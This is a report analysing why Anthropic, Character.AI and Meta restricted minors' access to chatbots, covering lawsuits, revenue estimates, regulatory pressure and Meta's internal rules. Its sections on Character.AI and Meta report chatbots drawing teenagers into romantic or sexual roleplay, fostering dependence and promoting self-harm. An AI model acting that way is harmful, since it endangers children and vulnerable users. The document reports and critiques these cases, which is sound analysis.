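Anthropic's rule covers its own consumer product. In 2024, the company changed its policy to let other organisations offer products built on its models to minors, according to Global Village Space's *Anthropic Updates Policy to Allow Minors to Use AI Systems*. A 14-year-old who can't open a Claude account may therefore talk to the same model in a tutoring app, possibly without knowing it.

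Developers who use Claude in products for minors must tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, and are responsible for complying with child-safety and privacy laws such as COPPA. They should also add safeguards suited to their product, which may include age verification, content filters, monitoring and advice for children on safe use. Anthropic may supply a "child-safety system prompt", a set of background instructions for the model, but warns that such measures can fail. It says it will audit developers periodically, and it can suspend those who ignore its requests.

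It isn't entirely clear how binding these conditions are. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* refers to the safeguards the company "requires" of anyone serving minors, but the guidelines themselves say developers "should" adopt them and give age verification and filtering as examples. If a developer hasn't adopted them and has a high rate of violations, Anthropic "may ask" it to do so. Under that wording, a developer could launch an app for children without an age check and face no penalty until there had been repeated violations.

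On a charitable reading, Anthropic leaves minors to whoever can best supervise them. The company behind a reading app can get a child's age from a parent or school, keep the conversation on books and alert an adult to trouble. Anthropic may see only the app's requests, with little to identify the child. Anthropic makes this argument itself, telling developers that they are "best positioned to address risks" because they control the product and know its users. The policy would then be consistent with the stated reason for the age limit, since a chatbot that only helps with fractions exposes a child to fewer dangers than one that will discuss any subject at any hour.

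A more sceptical reading is that Anthropic moves the legal and reputational risk to app developers while still earning fees from children's use. The developer has to comply with the privacy law and build the safeguards, and its name is on the app if a child comes to harm.

Much of the risk would still stay with Anthropic, though. Its contract with a developer doesn't bind a child's family, who could still try to sue Anthropic as the supplier of the model, and reporters would probably mention Claude. The audits are also an odd choice for a company that only wants to keep its distance, because they could produce evidence, useful to a plaintiff, that it knew about a dangerous app and let it continue.

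The details of the guidelines nevertheless fit the sceptical reading somewhat better. If supervision were the main concern, we would expect Anthropic to demand much more from a companion chatbot that teenagers would typically use alone than from a classroom tool with a teacher present. The guidelines apply the same list to both. We would also expect Anthropic to insist on safeguards before launch. A record of apps it had rejected or suspended over child safety would be good evidence for the charitable reading, and better evidence than the wording of its policies.

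### How much revenue the rule costs

Anthropic gives up very little by excluding minors, because it earns most of its money from businesses. Its IPO filing in October 2026 reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that all of this came from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, and none from advertising. A company that sells advertising can profit from a teenager who never pays, but a teenager on Anthropic's free plan brings in no money and uses computing capacity that Anthropic could sell to someone else.

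The published figures don't neatly separate consumers from businesses, but they do limit how large the consumer share can be. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile that draws on the amended filing, subscriptions, including business plans, produced 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months accounted for 74% of revenue in that period, and some 40 million smaller customers accounted for the other 26%. Hardly any individuals spend $100,000 a year on a chatbot, so nearly all consumer revenue must fall within that 26%, which also includes many small businesses. This is consistent with an estimate by PitchBook (2026), made before the filing, that business customers provided 80% of revenue.

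Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic's total revenue over the 12 months was about $35 billion, of which smaller customers paid about $9 billion. If admitting teenagers increased that $9 billion by 5%, Anthropic would gain roughly $460 million a year, or 1.3% of its revenue. The 5% is an assumption and is probably high. Few teenagers can afford the cheapest individual plan at $20 a month, let alone the larger ones at $100 or $200, and some of the $9 billion comes from small firms whose spending would not change.

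The loss of future customers is harder to estimate. A 16-year-old who learns to program with a competitor's chatbot may still prefer it at 22. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. Anthropic therefore has more reason than most to want new users. But it sells mainly to employers, who often choose the tools their staff use, so early habits are less valuable to it.

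Anthropic has to weigh these modest gains against the damage a scandal could do to its main business. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reported that nearly 2,000 customers pay it $1 million or more a year and that the five largest provide about a quarter of its revenue. Many of its customers pay by usage, without a long-term commitment. If a child's death led even one of its largest customers to leave, Anthropic could lose more than teenagers would ever have paid it. Commercial caution would therefore be enough to explain the rule, even at a company that didn't care about children.

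Anthropic's legal form makes little difference here. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. That duty would help its directors defend a costly decision to protect children, but excluding minors costs so little that they could defend the rule on financial grounds alone.

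The rule thus meets only one of the two tests of genuine concern, since Anthropic adopted it before families began to sue but gave up almost nothing by doing so. Its enforcement meets only the other test. Anthropic described its classifiers in December 2025 and the Yoti checks in May 2026, after families had sued both Character.AI and OpenAI, so outside pressure explains these measures more plausibly than it explains the rule. The app-store block is openly a response to state laws, but those laws don't explain the Yoti checks, which Anthropic doesn't limit to particular states. Enforcement does cost Anthropic revenue, since every mistaken suspension locks out an adult who may be paying up to $200 a month.

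## Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat from minors

Anthropic's terms have always barred minors from using Claude, so the company lost few users by excluding them. Character.AI, by contrast, had about two million users who said they were under 18. In October 2025, it announced that they could no longer have open-ended chats with its characters. By then, several families had sued it, a federal agency was asking how it treated children, and its computing bills were far higher than its revenue.

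### A platform built on conversation

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in November 2021 after leaving Google. Users talk with "Characters", most of them made by other users. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint in a consumer-protection suit, lists among them celebrities, self-described therapists, and figures from children's programmes such as *Bluey* and *Paw Patrol*. The company told users that "Characters are good at pretending to be real" and, according to Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, marketed the service as "AI that feels alive".

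Conversation is Character.AI's product, and a user can return to the same character every evening for months. A student using a homework assistant, by contrast, has no particular reason to keep talking to it once the essay is finished.

The founders had worked on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release publicly. In a 2023 interview that Kentucky quotes, Shazeer said large companies had concerns about "launching products that can say anything" and that a startup could move faster. Kentucky infers that the founders knowingly disregarded danger to children. The remark shows that Shazeer knew the technology was risky, but he could have been thinking mainly of embarrassing answers. It is also weak evidence about the later ban, because neither founder was running the company by then. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars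 Declares Bankruptcy* that they returned to Google in 2024 with dozens of colleagues, as part of a deal that brought Character.AI $2.7 billion. Karandeep Anand was chief executive when the company announced the ban.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long and intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots, including one that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn her son into a sexual and emotional relationship and contributed to his death.

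The company announced new measures against sexual conversations with minors on the day she sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It had probably been working on them already, but the timing suggests it wanted them to be part of its public response to the lawsuit. The measures changed what characters could say to teenagers but still allowed open-ended conversations.

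In court, the company argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars lawsuits over harm from words in any medium. *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the defendants compared the characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed part of the complaint but let most of it go ahead. Courthouse News quoted her as saying that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind most chatbots.) In her view, the company had to explain how chatbots resemble games and why the resemblance matters.

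According to Eric Goldman's blog, Conway said only that she was not prepared to treat the chatbots' output as speech "at this stage", so the company could have tried again later with a better argument. Many reports overstated this as a ruling that chatbots have no free-speech protection. According to the Free Speech Center, Conway also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' messages, and let Garcia pursue Google over its alleged role in developing the technology. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by a US free-speech group, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory.

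Conway also accepted that the app could count as a product, so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design and not the ideas its characters expressed. This made it safest for plaintiffs to challenge the app's design, such as whether it checked ages or how human the characters seemed, because claims about particular sentences would still face the free-speech argument.

The defendants had no automatic right to an immediate appeal, so the case could move to discovery and towards a trial. Losing this motion made it more expensive for Character.AI to keep defending the case, even though no court had found it liable.

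### More families, the states and the Federal Trade Commission

A second group of families sued in December 2024 (Law360, *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc*), and families in Colorado sued later. Several states began investigating after Garcia's suit. In September 2025, Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Doe (2025), another mother, testified that her son had become paranoid, lost 20 pounds and cut himself in front of his siblings. She said she learned only later that Character.AI's chatbots had exposed him to sexual exploitation for months.

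Testimony like this shows what parents believe happened, often with supporting chat records, but it can't establish how much of a child's decline the chatbot caused. It does suggest why parents found the product hard to supervise. A parent who glances at a teenager's screen may see a harmless sentence and not realize it is part of a months-long relationship with the chatbot.

That same month, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children from the risks of companion chatbots. The orders went to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The Commission asked how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm, inform parents and enforce age limits. It can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, but it can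 use what it learns in later enforcement.

The inquiry added to the pressure on Character.AI, but it can't fully explain the ban, because OpenAI received the same kind of order and kept open-ended chat for teenagers. Character.AI depended more on companionship and roleplay, which were its main business, and families had been suing it for longer.

### The October 2025 announcement

Character.AI announced the ban on 29 October 2025, a day after two senators introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill to keep minors away from AI companions. Until the cut-off on 25 November, the company limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit gradually.

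The company said it would combine its own age model with outside tools such as Persona to find minors who had claimed to be adults, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that during the transition, the company would judge age by the type of character a user chose to talk to. That signal is weak because many adults like cartoon characters and many 15-year-olds prefer characters written for adults. Minors could still read their old chats after the cut-off.

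In its statement, Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators about the content teenagers might encounter and the effects of open-ended chat "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company said it decided on the change after considering this feedback and the views of safety experts and parents. Elsewhere in the statement, it called the ban "the right thing to do given the questions that have been raised" (quoted in The American Bazaar).

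Character.AI is unusually open here about outside pressure, since it could have presented the decision as purely public-spirited without mentioning regulators. But it left out the lawsuits, which Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) named alongside pressure from lawmakers as the background to the decision.

The company also never said that open-ended chat harms teenagers, only that others had asked whether it might. It had good reason to choose that wording because a wrongful-death case was pending. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 would normally stop Garcia's lawyers from using the ban as proof of fault, but it would less clearly cover a public admission that the product had been hurting children. The wording is therefore consistent with the company privately believing its product was harmful, or with it simply wanting the questions to stop.

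In an interview with *The New York Times*, which Edwards quotes, Anand said that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment". This is a much stronger statement than the official one, especially from the head of a chatbot entertainment company. He also told CNBC that he hoped the move would raise the bar for everybody else. He may have been sincere, but Character.AI would also lose less if its competitors gave up teenage users too.

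### An objection to the product's form

The statement's phrase about content controls implies that no improvement to the filters could have solved the problem.

A content filter examines messages, usually one or a few at a time, and blocks those in a forbidden category, such as sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. Even if a filter made no mistakes, a lonely 14-year-old could still spend four hours a night with a character that remembers their day, always has time for them, never gets bored and tells them it missed them. Each message would correctly pass the filter, because none is harmful by itself. If the teenager sleeps less, stops seeing friends and comes to prefer the character to people who sometimes disagree, the harm comes from the relationship as a whole, so a stricter filter would not prevent it.

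On this account, the features that matter are the ones that define the product: a persistent personality, an endless conversation and a chatbot that behaves as though it cares. The tests that count ChatGPT's harmful answers can't detect this kind of harm either, so a chatbot could score perfectly on all of them and still be bad for a teenager.

This argument supports changing the form of the product, but it doesn't necessarily require a ban. Character.AI could have made the two-hour limit permanent or reduced it to half an hour. It could have erased a character's memory each night, removed romantic characters, or had characters remind users that they were talking to software and suggest talking to someone they knew. Any of these would have weakened the relationship while leaving teenagers some of the fun. The company adopted only the time limit, and only for four weeks. It may have doubted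 that half-measures would work, or it may have thought that a judge and the public would understand a complete ban more easily.

The argument applies to a 19-year-old as much as to a 17-year-old, yet Character.AI kept open-ended chat for adults. Teenagers are probably more vulnerable on average, which could justify setting an age limit somewhere, but an isolated adult can become just as attached. The argument would also apply to general assistants whenever teenagers use them as confidants, as many do.

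It also doesn't clearly show whether the company acted out of concern for children or fear of liability. Conway had let the families challenge the app's design, and better filters would have left much of that design in place. In the summer of 2025, a lawyer trying to reduce the company's liability and a psychologist worried about dependence would therefore both have advised changing the form of the product.

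The activities that replaced open-ended chat partly show how seriously Character.AI took its own reasons for removing it. In Stories, the best known, a teenager chooses characters and a scenario and then follows the plot. It has no friend who waits for the user to come back, so it addresses the objection to open-ended chat. But the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Stories shows minors explicit and romantic relationships and violence. If the allegation is true, Character.AI fixed the format of its teen product but still has a more ordinary problem with its content.

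### How many lawsuits would make withdrawal pay?

A company that cared only about money would stop serving minors if the expected legal costs of serving them exceeded the revenue they brought in. Character.AI's bankruptcy a year later revealed enough about its finances for a rough calculation. According to a declaration by Colin Adams, its chief executive by then, which 404 Media reported and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises, total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month and subscription revenue at $2.8 million. At roughly $8 per subscription, at most about 350,000 people were paying, or fewer than 2% of users.

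The calculation needs these inputs:

- **Number of minors: 2 million.** This is 10% of 20 million monthly users, as reported. It counts only those who gave an age under 18.
- **Yearly revenue per minor: $3.18.** This assumes that every month was as good as the best one ($5.3 million × 12 ÷ 20 million users) and that minors brought in as much as adults. Both assumptions are probably too generous, because few teenagers have a credit card.
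- **Cost per lawsuit: $5 million, including legal fees.** This is purely an assumption, because the companies have not disclosed what they paid to settle. Google was a co-defendant and may have paid part of it.
- **Effect of the ban:** It is assumed to end all revenue from these minors, although some would in fact stay for Stories and see advertisements.

Withdrawal then costs about $6.4 million a year in revenue (2 million × $3.18). At $5 million per lawsuit, the break-even point is 1.3 lawsuits a year, so the ban would pay for itself if it prevented two. The next table shows how the break-even number changes with the two least certain assumptions.

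| Assumed yearly revenue per minor | $1 million per suit | $5 million per suit | $20 million per suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| $3.18 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| $10 | 20 | 4 | 1 |

Only the bottom-left corner of the table, where minors bring in a lot of money and lawsuits cost little, gives a number that would have seemed unlikely to Character.AI in 2025.

These figures also exclude the cost of serving minors. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, or $6 per user per year, nearly twice the average revenue per user at the peak. If minors used as much computing per person as the average user, their conversations cost $12 million a year. Some of that spending, such as the cost of adapting models, didn't depend on the number of users. But if just over half of it varied with use, the company was losing money on minors, and the ban would have saved it money even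 if it prevented no lawsuits.

There are two reasons to think the real balance was less favourable to a ban. First, investors and potential buyers often value a startup for its growth, so losing a tenth of its users could hurt Character.AI even if those users were unprofitable. EMARKETER also noted that the ban could make it harder for advertisers to reach a generation with high spending potential, and Character.AI had only begun showing advertisements in the app in mid-2025. Second, the ban may prevent fewer lawsuits than the number of users it covers suggests, because the teenagers most likely to lie about their age to keep a companion are presumably those most attached to it, who are also most at risk.

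Even so, the ban doesn't look like much of a financial sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of concern for children. Saving money can't fully explain the ban either. In 2024, the company was spending $13.8 million a month on computing, and serving minors probably made even less financial sense then, but it kept them. By October 2025, it faced more lawsuits, Conway's ruling and greater attention from regulators. The timing therefore points to legal and political pressure, and the company had little to lose by giving in.

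### What happened to teenagers after the cut-off

The public figures don't show how many teenagers left. Kentucky's complaint of January 2026 put monthly users at more than 20 million, but that figure came from an article published before the ban. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company still held 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors a year after the cut-off, out of about 21 million. Some of the account holders may use Stories, and others may not have opened the app since the cut-off.

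The age check may have been easy to get around, at least at first. In its lawsuit against Character.AI, Kentucky alleged that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate, and that the restriction in practice covered only those who admitted to being under 18. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, also warned that users could easily enter a fake age, but its guide describes the ban as still in preparation, so the warning may predate the new checks.

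Teenagers who had confided in a character for a year had 27 days to get used to losing it, and a more effective age check would have put more of them in that position. If the company was right to worry about attachment, the users who most needed protection were also the ones a sudden end would hurt most. Reducing the daily limit in steps was sensible, and being able to reread old chats may have softened the loss for some teenagers or prolonged it for others. A longer transition, with a way to reach a counsellor from within the app, would have been kinder, but it would have kept at-risk teenagers in open-ended chat for longer while families were suing.

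Evidence is lacking on how these teenagers fared, which matters in deciding whether other companies should copy the ban. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized'* described exceptional anger among Character.AI's users about advertisements, usage limits and guardrails in general, but it is hard to know how many of those complaining were minors. Anyone who wanted a replacement could find one. Companion apps earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

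The company's finances were already bad before the ban, which did not obviously ruin them. Its computing costs fell to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026. Adams credited cheaper hardware and the use of openly available models, though the end of minors' chats may also have helped. In August, the company was still losing $8–9 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company blamed legal costs for part of its failure but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

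### Settlements and Kentucky's lawsuit

In January 2026, ten weeks after Character.AI announced the ban, the company and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contained no settlement terms or admission of liability. The Colorado families signed their agreements by late July, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026), but a judge still had to approve them because the plaintiffs were minors.

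Because the cases settled, no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to Sewell Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other judges can follow her reasoning but don't have to. A trial was also the public's best chance to see what executives had written to each other about teenagers. Without those documents, we can't tell whether anyone at Character.AI had proposed removing open-ended chat before the lawsuits. Such a proposal would be the best available evidence of genuine concern.

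Kentucky sued Character.AI the day after the January settlement filings. A state enforcing its consumer-protection law can argue that the company misled parents by calling safety a priority while selling an unsafe product, without having to prove that the product caused a particular death. Kentucky considered the voluntary ban inadequate and criticised the company for leaving other features open to minors.

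### The sale of the platform

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, states worried mainly that its limits on minors might not outlast the bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general told the court that the limits were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

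The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million for the platform, including users' private chats. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential. Hong reports that the proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections. In late November, a larger group of 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms or at least exclude children's conversations.

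Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but on different terms. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will receive no accounts or data of under-18 users. The change came eight days after the attorneys general announced their objection, so their pressure is the most likely explanation. The buyer more than tripled its opening bid for a platform without those accounts, which is another sign that minors were worth little to the business.

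Excluding known minors' accounts from the sale will remove those users from the platform altogether, including those who use only Stories. It won't affect teenagers who registered as adults, whose chats will pass to the new owner with everyone else's. It also doesn't stop the new owner from letting teenagers sign up again. Smirks and Pangs says it is committed to Character.AI's safety standards, but the attorneys general want the court to forbid any transfer of the platform without the safeguards that state laws on consumer protection and companion chatbots require. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

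## Meta's limits on teenagers after press reports about its chatbots

Meta's case is a better test than Character.AI's of the claim that companies restrict minors because they fear bad press. Meta deleted some of its chatbot rules after a reporter asked about them, before the public had read them. Character.AI cited news reports as one reason for ending open-ended chat for minors, but families had already sued it, so it is hard to tell how much the reports mattered.

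### The rules that Reuters obtained

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out which answers staff and contractors should accept when building and training Meta's AI products, including the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the Reuters article, which Global News reprinted as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to praise a child's body, and one example involved an eight-year-old. The rules prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other passages allowed chatbots to invent medical information or help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

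According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. The rules are therefore hard to blame on one careless author, although people who approve a 200-page document may not have read every example. Under the rules, acceptable answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the document is good evidence that Meta tolerated romantic talk with children, but not that it wanted its chatbots to start it.

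Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said already banned content that sexualises children. Stone admitted Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. He also said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about, and Meta declined to share the revised document.

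*The Wall Street Journal* reported on the problem before Reuters did. In April 2025, it found that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages and that some played sexualised minors, according to DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a reprint of a later Reuters article. The rule on romantic conversations was still in place four months later, so embarrassing reports about the chatbots' behaviour had apparently not been enough to remove it. Reuters reported a written rule that Meta's own lawyers had approved, which was harder to explain away.

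### Senators and attorneys general

Two senators quickly wrote to Meta. Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in a letter of 15 August, told its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to preserve the relevant records and hand over documents. He complained that Meta had made retractions "only after this alarming content came to light". Senator Ed Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, went further and urged the company, "again", to keep minors off its chatbots altogether. He found it "inexplicable" and "unacceptable" that the rule had ever existed, although Meta had since called it an error. The Guardian's *Meta faces backlash over AI policy that lets bots have ‘sensual’ conversations* (2025) reported that the singer Neil Young had quit Meta's platform.

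State attorneys general had more power to force changes because they could investigate and sue. Texas opened an investigation into Meta and other companies, and the Federal Trade Commission included Meta in its September inquiry into companion chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in December 2023 over child safety on its platforms. Although Meta didn't release its AI companions until early 2024, the lawsuit let Torrez's office obtain internal messages about them.

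### From new training to a closed product

Meta soon announced "interim changes". According to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025), the company blocked both romantic conversations and conversations about self-harm with teenagers. It also blocked their access to some personas, such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", and left them with chatbots for education and creativity. Spokesperson Stephanie Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. She conceded more than Stone, who had blamed a few passages that he said contradicted otherwise sound policies.

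In October 2025, Meta said that its chatbots' answers to teenagers would follow standards inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over. After an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, Meta later added a note to the announcement saying that the association had neither worked on the settings nor endorsed them. On 17 October, Meta also promised controls that would let parents block particular AI characters or all of them, but not turn off the Meta AI assistant. Fortune (2025) noted that parents would see the topics their children discussed, but not the full chats.

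Meta had not yet released these controls when it announced, on 23 January 2026, that it was pausing teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide. The pause covered anyone who had given a teenage birthday and anyone Meta's age-prediction system identified as a likely teenager. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reported that Meta planned a version for teenagers limited to subjects such as education, sport and hobbies.

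That plan is puzzling, because Mosseri and Wang had said in October that teenagers could already talk only to characters focused on those subjects. If the limits worked, the pause removed little danger, and if they didn't, Meta had a safety reason for the pause that it chose not to give. Some evidence suggests they didn't work. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, an expert witness for New Mexico, cited Meta's own tests, in which its chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time. That figure is the worst result, not the average, and McCoy was testifying for Meta's opponent. Even so, results like that would give a company good reason to withdraw the product from teenagers while rebuilding it.

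Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant during the pause, although testers had found dangers besides romance. Common Sense Media reported that Meta's safety systems failed vulnerable teenagers in both the assistant and the companion-style characters, and that both readily promoted suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Meta stopped teenagers from using the product that had caused the most embarrassment but let them keep using another with some of the same faults. It may have judged the assistant useful enough to repair without suspending their access.

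### What Meta's staff wrote in 2024

On 26 January, three days after Meta announced the pause, Torrez's office made some of the company's internal messages public in a filing. The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected its safety staff's advice and refused to impose reasonable guardrails against sexually exploitative conversations with children. The messages support some parts of this allegation better than others.

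In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic characters under 18. Sinha did not think this was "advisable or defensible", and Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. Safety staff saw a serious problem early, but it concerned adults talking to fictional minors rather than real minors talking to chatbots.

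Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with them on that point. In a February 2024 message, an employee relayed his view that adults should not have romantic conversations with under-18 characters. He also wanted to block explicit conversations with "at least" younger teenagers, which left it unclear whether he wanted to block them for older ones. Stone defended Meta by saying that even the documents the state had selected showed Zuckerberg giving these instructions.

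The summary of a meeting on 20 February records that Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its policy in terms of choice and "non-censorship". Its example is letting adults have "racier" conversations about sex. The summary therefore supports the claim that he overruled more cautious colleagues, but is weaker evidence that he did so on protections for children.

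In the most damaging messages, from March 2024, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls and that staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. One said that they had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused and called it Zuckerberg's decision. This evidence is second-hand, and the filing contained no message written by Zuckerberg himself. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents", but he did not address the parental controls in either of his quoted replies. Meta announced such controls 19 months after these messages and presented them as help for busy parents.

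An email from Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global policy until early 2025, is the most direct evidence about the fear of bad press. Clegg worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual interactions. He asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for" and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". He gave this warning before the scandal, but Meta's rules still allowed romantic conversations with children in August 2025. The company changed the rules only when a reporter had obtained the document containing them.

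### The verdict and the judge's order

New Mexico's case was mainly about Facebook and Instagram, and the jury had to decide whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. On 24 March 2026, after a seven-week trial, the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. Jurors counted violations by estimating how many minors used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that a chatbot harmed anyone. Meta said it would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

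Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, held that it had and ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, mostly for mental health treatment.

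Chatbots take up very little of the 67-page judgment. Judge Biedscheid relied on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, that adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions. He criticised Meta's response, writing that the company had spent much of the proceedings explaining how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that users didn't use the chatbots as instructed.

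Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent minors in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. Meta said it already prohibited much of this, so the order would mainly turn a company policy into a duty that a court can enforce. The order would not require Meta to keep its AI characters closed to teenagers. A new teen version could comply if it reliably avoided romance and sex.

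The order may not change much for some time. It applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new measures, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta has said it will appeal, and Torrez told KANW (2026), a New Mexico radio station, that the appeal could take "months, if not years". Meta's obligations last for five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if the company pays a bond.

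Later in August, Meta settled a separate lawsuit with 51 other attorneys general for up to $18 billion over ten years. AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control* lists terms that include better age checks and a default limit of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook for under-18s. A federal judge signed the agreement on 26 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Torrez told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that he had hoped the settlement would include New Mexico's "direct ban" on romantic chatbot interactions with minors. It did not, and he was already drafting a state law on chatbots.

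Meta still decides the limits on its AI characters for most American teenagers. In its announcement, last revised in April 2026, the company calls the pause temporary and gives no date for the characters' return.

### Press, regulators or the trial

Setting Meta's changes beside the events around them helps to separate the possible causes.

| Date | Reports and official action | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
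| January–March 2024 | Safety staff raise objections inside Meta | Releases AI companions without the parental controls that some staff wanted |
| April 2025 | *The Wall Street Journal* reports sexual roleplay | Keeps the rule allowing romantic talk with children |
| Early August 2025 | Reuters sends questions about the rules | Deletes the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children |
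| From mid-August 2025 | Reuters publishes its report; Hawley demands records | Blocks romance, self-harm and some personas for teenagers |
| September–October 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies | Announces film-style limits and parental controls |
| January 2026 | Two trials approach; New Mexico's filing becomes public | Closes AI characters to teenagers worldwide |
| August 2026 | New Mexico judge issues his order; 51 attorneys general settle | Says it will appeal the order; agrees to better age checks in the settlement |

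Press scrutiny explains the deletions in early August very well. Meta made them before Reuters published its report, removed only what would have looked worst in print, and gave up almost nothing.

The interim changes fit this explanation less well. They covered romance, which reporters had written about, but also self-harm, which was not among the findings in Reuters' report on the rules. Meta may have included self-harm because it expected the next report to be about that.

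Regulators may have had more influence on the parental controls. The Federal Trade Commission had asked companies how they inform parents about chatbots, and a month later Meta promised to show parents what their children were discussing. But Meta could have answered those questions without announcing a new product. Meta already needed to reassure parents, and the inquiry probably made the controls more attractive.

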